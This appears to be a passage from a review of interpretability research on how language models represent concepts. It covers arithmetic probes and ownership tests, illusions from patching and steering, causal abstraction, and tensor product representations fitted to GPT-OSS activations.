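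Finally, the researchers test the effect on the output by ablating and patching the activation at the "=" token. In the example, ablation removes what distinguishes 1 from the other digits, and patching inserts the last digit of a different answer. They do both for the whole probe subspace and for the manifold basis, which is the five or fewer directions in that subspace that the shape occupies.

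Disturbing any part of an activation might do some harm, so they subtract the average effect of ablating five random subspaces with the same number of directions. A shape counts as affecting the output if ablating its manifold basis changes the score of the correct answer by at least 0.5 after this subtraction. A change of 0.5 shifts the correct answer's odds against a token with an unchanged score by a factor of about 1.65.

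### Mostly inherited shapes

As noted earlier, 89% of the cells with unchanged activations were decodable. Most of the others had too little data to test, and only 20 failed because they lacked a direction. Decodability therefore hardly distinguishes one concept from another.

The ribbon had the most evidence in 1,208 of the 1,457 cells with a fitted shape, and the torus in 230. The candidate helix had only one period, while Kantamneni and Tegmark's original helix had four, so this result doesn't refute theirs.

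The shape was inherited in 1,077 (81%) of the 1,330 cells where ownership could be judged, including all 30 cells for the last digit of the answer. In the table, a column sum adds the digits or partial products in one column, and a running sum also includes the carry from the column to its right.

| Kind of concept | Shapes judged | Owned | Passed all four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger or smaller input, or their difference | 252 | 108 | 10 |
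| Running sums | 180 | 49 | 7 |
| Digits of the inputs | 298 | 33 | 2 |
| Column sums | 151 | 30 | 7 |
| Inputs | 124 | 25 | 17 |
| Partial products | 98 | 5 | 3 |
| Sum in addition | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Digits of the answer | 129 | 0 | 0 |
| Carries | 88 | 0 | 0 |

On average, ablating the probe subspace lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points, and ablating the manifold basis lowered it by 7.7 points, or 61% as much. For addition, this ratio was 70% in GPT-J but only 32% in Llama. Owned shapes affected the output about as often as inherited ones (41% and 42%).

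Only 46 cells passed all four tests. They represent 26 combinations of model, task, layer and concept, because a concept can pass in more than one form of the activations. The total is low partly because each cell had to meet several criteria at once. Passing required a stricter grade of evidence for the shape, which 419 of the 1,330 cells reached. If that grade, ownership and an effect on the output were unrelated, about 33 cells would pass.

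One of the 46 is the tens column sum (2 + 1 = 3 for 23 + 17) for addition in GPT-J at layer 20. Removing the two tens digits took away 70% of the variation in the probe subspace, yet the evidence gap rose from 29,580 to 55,758. The remaining variation, like the third number in the example with 0 and 1, contains something that the two digits, coded separately, do not account for.

### What the ownership test can detect

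An inherited verdict was almost guaranteed for the last digit of a product. Only three products of two single-digit numbers end in 1 (1, 21 and 81), so the average activation for answers that end in 1 is a weighted average of the averages for these three products. The same holds for the other digits, so removing every direction that separates the products also removes every direction that separates their last digits. Kumar and colleagues expected the verdict for this reason.

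The test would give this result even if the model had a separate code for the digit. Suppose an activation has one number for the product and another for its last digit, so that the products 1, 21 and 22 are encoded as (1, 1), (21, 1) and (22, 2). The differences between these points span both dimensions, so removing the product also deletes the number for the last digit.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that, under certain conditions, a probe for one concept uses features of a correlated concept even when the first concept's features would be enough. Removing what the probe found can then damage the model's representation of the correlated concept.

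The verdict also depends on which related concepts are listed. In two-digit multiplication, the only concept listed for the units column sum is the units product. These are the same quantity, so the shape for the sum can be judged inherited even though no different concept is involved. Inputs and their digits are on each other's lists, and 80% of the shapes for inputs and 89% of those for their digits were judged inherited. These verdicts don't establish whether the code for inputs or the code for their digits is more basic.

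Leaving a variable off the list can have the opposite effect, making a shape seem to belong to a concept when it doesn't. The lists for column sums in addition include each digit separately but not the pair. If GPT-J had memorised a separate entry for each pair of digits, part of that code could remain after the listed variables were removed and be mistaken for a code for the sum. So even a shape that seems to belong to the column sum could come from something like a lookup table.

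Projection removes only what lies along the chosen directions, so a related concept that is encoded nonlinearly may survive. The rule for Δ also doesn't account for how much of a shape remains. If the gap fell from 1,000 to 900, the shape would count as inherited, even though the evidence for it would still be overwhelming.

A more direct test holds the concept's value fixed and changes the related concept. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) did this with concepts in ordinary text. Klein trained probes to distinguish surgeons' biographies from nurses', using data in which occupation and gender were strongly correlated, and then changed only the person's gender in the text. Among probes for Qwen2.5-7B with nearly the same accuracy, this change moved the probe's score by 9% to 42% of the average gap between surgeons and nurses. When gender and occupation were unrelated in the training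 data, the change caused little consistent shift.

The product of the units digits determines the last digit of the answer, but a researcher can change that product and keep the last digit. For example, 23 × 17 = 391 and 21 × 11 = 231 both end in 1, though their units products are 21 and 1. A representation of the last digit should treat the two problems alike, while a representation of the units product should distinguish them. Similarly, a representation of the tens column sum should treat 2 + 1 and 3 + 0 alike, but a table of digit pairs need not.

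### Whether the model uses what a concept owns

The similar effects of owned and inherited shapes are hard to interpret, because the researchers ablated all the directions that a shape occupied before the removal of related concepts. Ablating the manifold basis for the tens column sum lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 35.5 points, but those directions probably also carried information about the two digits. Ablating only the part that remained after the removal would show whether GPT-J uses the sum itself.

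The random subspaces are also an easy comparison. Five random directions out of 4,096 hold about 0.1% of an activation's variation on average, so removing them should change very little. They show that the shape's directions matter more than nearly empty ones, but a fairer control would hold as much variation as the shape does. (The next section takes up a different problem, subspaces that affect the output through a pathway the model does not normally use.)

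A weak effect doesn't prove that the model ignores a concept. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small networks to close nested brackets. They could read the depth of nesting from the activations, but removing the depth directions had almost no effect. But when they stopped the network from attending to the opening bracket that each closing bracket had to match, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 97 points.

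Such a removal may leave the information in place. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) removed a probe's direction and trained a new probe on what was left, which recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. If an activation stores a value twice, as (y, y), deleting the first copy leaves the second, and the model fails only if it was using the first. When Jiang kept removing directions until linear probes failed, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, although removing a single direction had made some of their representations look unused. The manifold basis has at most five directions, so shapes that seemed to have no effect on arithmetic may still belong to concepts the models use.

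All these conclusions are about the "=" token, and other positions could lead to different ones. Feucht and colleagues found Llama's circle of months at the month token in every layer they probed, but at the last token they could find it reliably only from about layer 22, after Llama had added the numbers at layer 18.

### Concepts as separate items

A successful probe is therefore poor evidence that a concept is a discrete item inside the model. Probes succeed for almost all 108 concepts, even though many of them share directions and some are the same quantity under two names.

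But a shape inherited from another concept is not evidence against structure, since some concepts are defined or calculated from others. If a model represented "irrational" as the negation of "rational", removing "rational" might well remove much of the representation of "irrational" too. A model that works out 3 × 7 = 21 and then reads off the last digit uses the method taught in school, whether or not it stores that digit separately. The last digit's shape, though inherited, also affects the output. Ablating it lowered the correct answer's score by 0.78 in GPT-J, 0.82 in Pythia and 0.40 in Llama, after subtracting the effect of ablating random subspaces.

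To show that the last digit is a separate item, a researcher would have to move it without moving the rest of the product. For example, 19 × 19 = 361 ends in 1 because 9 × 9 = 81, which carries 8, while 23 × 18 = 414 ends in 4 because 3 × 8 = 24, which carries 2. Patching only the last digit from the first problem into the second should change the answer from 414 to 411. If the patch also transferred the carry of 8, the answer would be 471.

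## Why changing behaviour along a direction does not prove a symbol

In many interpretability experiments, researchers find a direction that separates texts about a concept from other texts, push a model's activations along it, and see the output change as expected. They then conclude that the model contains the concept as a unit. It is easy to draw this conclusion from the model that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge.

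A symbol for "irrational" would be a distinct item that the model uses in its own computation. It would contribute the same thing wherever it occurs, and it could fill a role in a larger structure, such as "the sum of a rational and an irrational number". Steering along a direction can change the output even if the model has no such item. Weak steering, like that of Gangloff's mathematical concept vectors, does not show that a concept is absent either.

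### Editing a graded quantity

English speakers can say "I gave her a book" or "I gave a book to her", and verbs differ in how strongly they favour one form. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) studies how Llama-2-13B represents this preference, called verb bias. It measures the bias of each of 22 verbs as a number between 0 and 1, using the probabilities the model gives to matching pairs of sentences. At 0.8, the form with "to" is about four times as probable as the other.

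People and language models tend to repeat a construction they have just seen. To reproduce this effect by steering, Zhou and colleagues gave Llama several sentences with the same verb and construction, recorded the activation at the last verb, and averaged it over ten such contexts. They then added this vector at the verb of a new sentence without context. From layer 15 onwards, the vector made Llama favour the construction used in the original contexts.

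Next they edited the verb bias inside the vector. They fitted a regression that predicts the bias from the vector, then made the smallest change to the vector that gave the prediction they wanted. Suppose, for simplicity, that the predicted bias is 0.5 + 0.1r, where r is the reading along the regression's direction. A verb with a bias of 0.7 has r = 2, and subtracting 4 from r lowers the prediction to 0.3.

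With unedited vectors, verbs that favoured "to" pushed new sentences further towards "to" than other verbs did. Zhou and colleagues reversed this relationship by replacing each bias b with 1 − b, and removed the differences between verbs by setting every bias to 0 or every bias to 1. Verb bias is a matter of degree, yet the intervention worked as well as any on a yes-or-no property, so a successful intervention doesn't show that the model represents something discrete.

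A symbolic program can use graded variables, since it can store 0.7 as easily as "true". But a number is either rational or irrational, and a single large push along a direction can't show whether a model treats rationality as all-or-nothing.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes an idealised case in which part of the activation affects later layers only through its sign. If a model represented rationality this way, moving the reading in small steps would leave the answer unchanged until the reading crossed zero, when the answer would switch. A steady change in the model's confidence would suggest that it weighs graded evidence instead.

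A surprising combination of verb and construction usually influences later sentences more strongly. Zhou and colleagues also found that the vectors contained a measure of this surprise, and that editing it shifted the model's preferences in proportion. But unedited vectors from surprising combinations did not have a stronger influence, so steering did not normally use this variable even though editing it had an effect.

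### A pathway the model does not normally use

An intervention can even create the variable it seems to reveal. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. The network turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1, and adds the results to get the output, 0 × x + 2 × 0 + 1 × x = x. The third value carries the signal. The first varies with the input but cannot affect the output. They call the second dormant because it is 0 for every input, although it would affect the output if it changed.

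Now suppose a researcher patches from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two values. The readings are 5/√2 and 1/√2, so the patch adds 4/√2 times the direction, or (2, 2, 0). The table compares this patch with others:

| What the patch replaces | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third value | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
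| The reading along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The reading along (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |
| Everything | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives exactly the output for 5, although the value that carries the signal is still 1. This happens because the first value differs between the inputs and the second affects the output. Patching always inserts a reading that some input produces, but no input produces the resulting combination (3, 2, 1).

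Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. Given the start of a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John then hands a drink to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". To find a direction that encodes which name comes first, they used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching along it produces the desired output. One such direction, among the neurons of layer 8, closed 46.7% of the gap between the model's scores for the two names. Patching all the neurons in that layer instead widened the gap by 8%. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that could not affect the output, the remainder closed 13.5% of the gap.

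They also report a successful case, in which a direction in the whole activation after layer 8 closed 140.7% of the gap, so the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. The direction kept most of this effect after the same kind of removal, and further experiments linked it to the attention heads that select the name.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the removal test also rejects good directions. In the tiny network, they split the direction of the third value, (0, 0, 1), into a part that cannot affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that can, (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching with only the second part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test classifies even the direction that carries the signal as an illusion.

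That figure depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, which makes the output 5. But the misleading direction also passes this version of the test, because removal leaves a multiple of (0, 2, 1) in both cases. Neither version of the test can distinguish the good direction from the misleading one in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial there, since rotating the hidden values swaps the directions' roles. They argue that in GPT-2, though, such a rotation would have to mix separate components of the model.

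Wu and colleagues also point out that patching the direction among GPT-2's neurons changed only 4.2% of the model's predictions, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to the same behaviour, so one that closes half the gap matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. In a second experiment, on recalling facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that this may only produce a direction that returns one answer.

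The two groups disagree about the word "illusion", but neither thinks that GPT-2 stores the order of the names in those neurons. Researchers can therefore measure an effect from a patch without having found a representation that the model uses.

Hidden pathways can also account for interventions that do change the answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu (2026) planted pathways in pretrained language models and kept them inactive on every benchmark prompt. When certain planted pathways were present during the training of distributed alignment search on a gender task, 81% to 100% of the method's successes ran mainly through them. This shows that the search uses such pathways when they exist, but the experiment does not measure how often they arise naturally.

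Even a large effect from patching one direction does not prove that the direction is a symbol. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation approximately add up to the effect of patching all of it. In the tiny network the sum is exact. The three single-direction patches change the output by 4, 4 and −4, and patching the whole activation changes it by 4. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the other parts together change the output in the opposite direction.

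Training a direction to change a model's output often selects one that has a larger effect than the whole activation. In a film-review task on the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz used distributed alignment search to find a direction in the last activation before the output. Patching this direction had three times the effect of replacing the entire activation. When they changed only the training objective, so that it aimed to match the effect of replacing the entire activation instead of rewarding ever larger effects, most of the excess disappeared.

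This criticism is weaker against the number helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to the activations rather than to the effect of patching, and patching in the fitted helix had a smaller effect than patching in the full activation.

### The same push in different contexts

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates true from false answers in Gemma 3 27B. They trained a probe on questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", each followed by "Yes" or "No". An early version scored false answers as true after they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it some reversed answers. They added such prompts to the training data to find a direction that tracks truth whatever the model has been told to say.

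Even this direction did not track the truth consistently. After a scripted conversation in which the model talked about the spiritual power of chakras and described itself as a god, false answers to questions about that topic scored as more factual than true ones. Scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same. When two copies of the model argued about whether they were conscious, the scores switched back and forth with the side the model was taking.

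For steering, Lampinen and colleagues used a different direction, fitted at the point just before the model answers. With no earlier conversation, pushing along this direction made the model more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras. After the chakras conversation, the same push made "no" more likely. On questions about consciousness, the push had similar effects with and without the earlier conversation. They studied only a few conversations and did not find the mechanism, but the chakras case shows that a direction's effect in one context need not hold in another.

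Mathematical writing changes context in a similar way. The usual proof that √2 is irrational begins by supposing that it is rational. A direction fitted on separate questions about √2 might track either what is true or what the current passage assumes. Only testing it within the proof would distinguish the two.

An effect that reverses between contexts doesn't rule out structure, though. If a model multiplies a truth value by 1 in ordinary text and by −1 inside a negation, the same change along the direction has opposite effects, as it would in a symbolic system. The direction's meaning then depends on the value that sets the sign, so the researcher has to find both the direction and that value.

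### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction, the theory behind Geiger and colleagues' definition of implementation, is a more demanding framework because it tests a whole algorithm instead of one direction. Researchers apply it using interchange interventions, another name for patching. They give a variable in the algorithm the value it takes on a second input, give the matching part of the network the value it takes on that same input, and check whether the algorithm and the network produce the same output. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which they do.

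The matching part rarely consists of whole units, so researchers first apply an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the activation in new coordinates. For example, with A = 1 and C = 3, the code that stores a pair of letters as a sum and a difference represents CA as (4, 2) and AC as (4, −2). The map turns these into (3, 1) and (1, 3), giving each letter its own coordinate. Replacing the first letter of CA with the first letter of AC gives (1, 1), and reversing the map gives (2, 0), the code for AA.

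This map is linear, like those in most such studies, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows non-linear ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
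- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with a spare unit in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

A map between activations and concepts can work like a list if its complexity is unlimited. Suppose a layer gives √2, √3, √4 and √9 the activations 5, 1, 4 and 2, in no meaningful order. The map can list 5 and 1 under "irrational" and 4 and 2 under "rational". After a swap, it can look up an activation that makes the later layers give the required answer. The sorting comes from the list rather than the layer, and a different list would work for a different algorithm that gives the same answers.

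Sutter and colleagues also trained non-linear maps, built from reversible neural networks. One task was to judge whether two pairs of items are both matched or both mismatched. On a small, untrained network with random weights, the most complex map reached more than 80% accuracy. On the task with two names, maps reached 100% on randomly initialised Pythia language models. The theorem doesn't cover these networks, because they don't solve the task, so the experiments show that the problem also occurs outside the theorem's conditions.

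The results do not refute linear methods. As the largest Pythia model in the study learned the task with names, linear maps became more accurate roughly in step with the model's own performance, whereas the most complex map was nearly perfect from the start. The accuracy of a linear map evidently depends more on what the network has learned. But conclusions drawn from linear maps assume that the network encodes the variable linearly. If rational numbers had readings of either −1 or 1 and irrational numbers had readings of 0, no single cut-off would separate them, and a linear method could miss a distinction that the model uses.

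As with probes, researchers therefore risk missing real variables if they use simple maps and finding variables that don't exist if they use complex ones. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is independent reason to expect linear encoding, but say they cannot formally justify this preference. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task.

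### A defence based on prediction

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and still defend causal abstraction. On their view, a permissive map gives an experimenter control over the network, so it is reasonable to say the network implements the algorithm. But a true claim of this kind may explain very little. A good explanation also describes the system compactly and predicts its behaviour on new inputs.

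They give the example of a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. If the child does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the two results, the child should also succeed with arrows, provided that the child can tell up from down. If the child has only memorised a list of familiar shapes and faces, there is no reason to expect success with arrows.

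One of Sutter and colleagues' experiments supports this defence. The non-linear maps did poorly when the test sentences used none of the names the maps were trained on. A variable for sentence order shouldn't depend on whether the people are called Mary and John or Juana and Kristi.

The defence explains why a list is a bad explanation, but it leaves the claim of implementation with little content of its own. Accurate prediction can't fully support that claim either. The map reached 80% accuracy on held-out problems with the random network, so it had learned something that extended beyond its training examples. If a map learns to compare items, it can compare new ones too, and the successful predictions are then due to both the network and the map. Geiger and colleagues recognise that the choice of map still matters, and suggest that suitable restrictions on it may depend on the kind of system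 and task.

### What stronger evidence would need

A more convincing experiment would edit only one part of a structure. Suppose a prompt defines x as 3/7 and asks for 1 − x, which is 4/7. A researcher then tries to patch in only the numerator from a prompt where x is 5/8. If the model represents the numerator separately, it should treat x as 5/7 and answer 2/7. If the patch transfers the whole fraction, the model should answer 3/8. Steering the model towards the general topic of fractions would not favour either answer.

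The researcher should fit the patch without ever using 5/7. The training examples could include 5 over other denominators and 7 under other numerators, so that predicting 2/7 depends on recombining familiar parts. The test should also vary the task and the wording, for example by asking which of two fractions is larger or writing "three sevenths". Feucht and colleagues took a step towards this with patches that carried a sum from a question about months into ordinary addition.

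Researchers should then repeat the fitting procedure, with the same kind of map and the same number of examples, on a copy of the network with random weights. This copy cannot subtract fractions, so if the patch makes it answer 2/7, the arithmetic must come from the map. A checkpoint from partway through training, when the model can write fractions but not yet subtract them, would be a stricter control. Replacing the whole activation in the trained model would show how large an effect to expect, and an edit with a much larger effect would be suspect.

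Mistakes offer another test, because Geiger and colleagues require that a representation be capable of being wrong. If unusual wording leads the model to misread 3/7 as 5/7 when subtracting it from 1, the part of the activation that encodes the numerator should resemble the encoding of 5, and the model should answer 2/7. Patching in the encoding of 3 should then correct the answer to 4/7.

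## Symbolic structure recovered from a model's activations

To change only the numerator of a fraction, a researcher has to know what the numerator contributes to the activation. One way to find out is to guess a formula that builds activations out of parts, then check whether the model's activations fit it. McCoy and colleagues did this for small networks and for language models, including one solving arithmetic problems. They concluded that the networks contain symbolic structure that nobody designed into them.

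### Adding and binding

Adding the vectors for an expression's symbols gives 4 − 7 and 7 − 4 the same activation, because the sum doesn't record which symbol is in which position. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. It also arises in logic, where "if P, then Q" differs from "if Q, then P", and in code, where the order of a function's inputs matters.

A tensor product representation, which Smolensky introduced in 1987, solves the problem by multiplying before it adds. Each filler has a vector f and each role has a vector r. Their tensor product, f ⊗ r, is a table that contains every entry of f multiplied by every entry of r. The tables for all the pairs add up to a table for the whole expression, and a last step turns this into an activation:

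h = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

The matrix W and the offset b are the same for every expression. They stretch, rotate and shift the result, and give it the right number of entries.

Suppose the vector for 4 is (1, 2), the vector for 7 is (3, 1), and the roles "first number" and "second number" have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). The minus sign contributes the same amount to both expressions, so we can leave it out. For 4 in the first role, the rows of the table are 1 × (1, 1) and 2 × (1, 1). The full calculation, with each table written as two rows, is:

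| | 4 − 7 | 7 − 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First number in its role | (1, 1), (2, 2) | (3, 3), (1, 1) |
| Second number in its role | (3, −3), (1, −1) | (1, −1), (2, −2) |
| Sum | (4, −2), (3, 1) | (4, 2), (3, −1) |

The first entries of the two rows are 4 and 3 in both sums, just as if we had added the vectors for 4 and 7. The second entries have opposite signs in the two sums, so they encode the order. If both roles had the vector (1, 1), the two sums would be identical and the order would be lost again.

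Recovering a filler is called unbinding. To recover the first number in 4 − 7, we take half the sum of each row: (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which gives (1, 2), the vector for 4. Half the difference of each row gives (3, 1), the vector for 7. The same steps applied to 7 − 4 give the vector for 7 first and then the vector for 4. Unbinding is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

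If W leaves the four entries unchanged and b is zero, the activations are (4, −2, 3, 1) and (4, 2, 3, −1). Another W might mix the entries so that no single activation means anything to a human reader. But if W loses no information, a network can undo the mixing and unbind as before.

Unbinding is a linear operation, like a linear probe. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) used this linearity to construct probes for the subject, verb and object of a sentence from a single fitted formula. These were largely as accurate as probes trained separately for each role. On this account, a probe for "the first number is 4" and one for "the second number is 4" both succeed because they recover the same vector for 4. If the model instead had an unrelated vector for each pair of number and position, the two probes would have nothing in common.

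### Replacing activations with a formula

In McCoy and colleagues' method, DISCOVER, the researchers first choose the fillers and roles. They search for the filler vectors, role vectors, W and b that bring the formula's output as close as possible to the model's activations on a set of training inputs. Then they give the model new inputs, replace its activations with the formula's output, and count how often the model still answers correctly. The search uses only activations, so the formula isn't fitted directly to the correct answers.

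The first test of this method used small networks that reverse a list of up to six letters. With roles that combine a letter's position from the left and from the right, the formula preserved at least 99.98% accuracy in each of ten networks. It worked poorly when every letter had the same role, which discards the order, and when roles counted positions only from the left, although that is a reasonable way to describe a list. These failures show that the method doesn't work with just any choice of roles, which makes its successes more informative.

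Having more roles doesn't explain the good fits either. One scheme describes each letter by its neighbours, much as Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network did with sounds. It has 729 roles, but it did worse in every case than the scheme that combines positions from both ends, which has 21. As a further check, McCoy and colleagues trained networks to sort the letters alphabetically, a task where the original order doesn't matter. The formula without positions worked fairly well for these networks.

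A good fit describes a network's finished activations, not how the network produces them. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that networks calculate tensor products. Their formula also covers several rival schemes for combining roles and fillers as special cases, so a good fit doesn't show which of these a network uses.

### GPT-OSS on arithmetic, logic, code and language

The most detailed experiments are on GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The arithmetic problems have the form a × b + c or a + b × c, with integers from −9 to 9. In the logic task, the model picks the conclusion that follows from two premises, such as "All gamblers are painters". In the code task, it works out what a short Python function does to a list of letters. The three language tasks are making a sentence passive, putting it into the present tense, and turning it into a question.

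Since the activation at a token can contain traces of earlier tokens, McCoy and colleagues assumed that it encodes that token and all those before it. Each role in their formula consists of two positions, the position of the word being encoded and the position of the token whose activation encodes it. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, "spy" has one role in the activation at "helped" and another in the activation at "poet". For arithmetic, the positions also specify whether a number is negative and which operators have appeared so far, which gives 185 roles.

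They fitted one formula for each of 25 layers and replaced the activations in all the layers at once with the formulas' outputs, except for the instructions and worked examples that start every prompt. GPT-OSS remained almost as accurate as before on all six tasks, with the largest drop, 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Formulas in which each token encodes only itself, or in which all positions are alike, did worse. In the language tasks, however, roles based on word order did nearly as well as roles based on grammar.

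These results concern how GPT-OSS stores a problem more than how it solves one. For the problem −2 + 3 × −4, the formula has a term for 3 and a term for −4 but none that depends on both, so no part of it represents their product, −12. GPT-OSS must therefore be able to do the multiplication later, at the tokens that follow the replaced ones, where it computes its own activations. It may normally start earlier, in which case the replacement would erase some partial results. That might be why arithmetic suffers most, though McCoy and colleagues did not test this.

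### Changing one part of an expression

We can also use the formula to edit an activation. To turn 4 − 7 into 7 − 4 in the small example, we subtract the tables for 4 in the first role and 7 in the second, then add those for 7 in the first role and 4 in the second. The net change is a table with rows (0, 4) and (0, −2). Adding it to the table for 4 − 7, with rows (4, −2) and (3, 1), gives the table for 7 − 4, with rows (4, 2) and (3, −1).

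McCoy and colleagues made edits of this kind in GPT-OSS and checked whether it answered as if the prompt had been different. In −2 + 3 × −4, changing the 3 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34. They tried 31 types of edit on 100 examples each, with an average accuracy of 0.903. These are some of the results:

| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Change one number in an arithmetic problem | 0.978 |
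| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 0.978 |
| Change which function a program calls | 0.95 |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 0.950 |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 0.980 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 0.892 |

The ten types that they discuss individually average 0.96, so the other 21 must average about 0.87.

Swapping two numbers is the most relevant edit for mathematical structure. Steering towards the topic of 3 or the topic of −2 could not produce the right answer, because the swap leaves the same numbers in the problem. Exchanging −2 and 3 in the problem above gives 3 + −2 × −4, which equals 11. Exchanging 3 and −4 would leave the answer at −14, so only swaps that change the answer are informative. The edits are also less open to the objection that Makelov and colleagues raised against directions trained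 to change the output, because McCoy and colleagues fitted their formula to the activations before looking at its effect on behaviour.

A further experiment tested whether the language edits move words to grammatical positions or just to places in the word order. Turning "the dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" into "the dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian" moves "popular" from the fifth word to the eighth. So does turning "the dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" into "the dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian", although the grammatical change is different. If only word order mattered, the edit for one sentence should work on the other. For pairs with prepositional phrases like these, a sentence's own edit succeeded at least 94% of the time and the other sentence's edit at most 7%. For pairs with relative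 clauses, the other sentence's edit succeeded up to 61% of the time, so word order seems to matter somewhat there.

All these edits change the activations at many tokens, because the formula assumes that each token leaves traces in later ones. McCoy and colleagues also tried changing only the activation at the edited word or number. Edits that replaced one item with another worked almost as well as before, but edits that moved an item to a new position became much less accurate. They conclude that GPT-OSS stores an item's identity mostly at its own token and spreads the structure over many tokens. After a local edit, the later tokens still carry traces of the old arrangement, and the model apparently relies on them. A researcher who looked for a number's role only at its own token could therefore miss much of it.

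### Combinations missing from the fit

A formula of this kind can fit well even if a model does not combine roles and fillers systematically. Suppose the vectors for 4 and 7 are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and so are the vectors for the two roles. The table for 4 in the first role then has a 1 in the top left corner and 0s elsewhere, and each of the other three pairs has its 1 in a different corner. Since W can turn each corner into any vector, the formula becomes a list with an unrelated entry for each pair. Fodor and Pylyshyn rejected this kind of code, in which "3 as numerator" and "3 as denominator" are unrelated entries.

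McCoy and colleagues demonstrated the problem with two networks whose design they knew. One combined roles and fillers by tensor products, while the other assigned a random vector to each pair of letter and position. The formula fitted both well.

In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), an independent group, met the same difficulty with a transformer trained only on lists of moves from games of Othello. Earlier researchers had found 192 directions in its activations, one for each of the 64 squares in each of three states (empty, own piece or opponent's piece). Lee and colleagues replaced these with a vector for each square, a vector for each state and a rule for combining them. The resulting probe was 99% accurate with little more than half as many parameters. But a probe of the same kind was also 99% accurate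 on artificial activations in which each combination of square and state had its own random vector.

The fitted vectors were more informative than the accuracy. For the real network, about 60% of the squares whose vectors were closest to a given square's vector were its neighbours on the board, well above the share for the artificial activations. Lee and colleagues conclude that the 192 directions share a structure, but they don't claim that the network represents the board as a tensor product.

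A stricter test is to leave some combinations out of the data used to fit the formula. McCoy and colleagues did this without changing the language model, which had already been trained on all of them. If the model uses one vector for 3 and another for the first position, both can be estimated from other examples, and the formula can then predict the representation of 3 in the first position. If the model has a separate code for every pair, the other examples give no basis for that prediction. When tested on the two networks of known design, the formula predicted the missing pairs in the systematic one and failed completely in the other.

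The baseline for success is the best score that a formula could get without systematic binding. Suppose the list is A M C D Q W, and the data used to fit the formula never had A in first place, C in third or D in fourth. The formula might place M, Q and W correctly and also identify the three remaining letters, but it would have to place them at random. Three letters can fill three places in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so it would be right one time in six. In general, the baseline for n missing letter-position pairs is 1/n!. With one missing pair, the baseline is 100%, because only one place is left, so only examples with two or more missing pairs can provide evidence of binding.

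The formula clearly beat this baseline for nearly all the small networks. It also did so, except in some first layers, for the seven language models in which McCoy and colleagues examined the activation at the end of a sentence or list. In GPT-OSS, it succeeded on logic, code and all three language tasks, but not on arithmetic.

The appendices give accuracies for two missing pairs, where the baseline is 0.50. The second column adds a penalty that pushes the formula to use fewer dimensions, which makes it harder to store a separate entry for every pair:

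| Task | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Logic | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Code | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Each language task | 1.00 | 1.00 |

McCoy and colleagues used these examples to choose the strength of the penalty, so the results in the second column may be slightly inflated. The baseline is also too low for arithmetic. If the two missing numbers are the ones being multiplied, swapping them doesn't change the answer, so a guess is always right. This is one of three possible pairs of missing numbers. If the three pairs are equally common, guessing would score about 0.67, which leaves arithmetic further behind.

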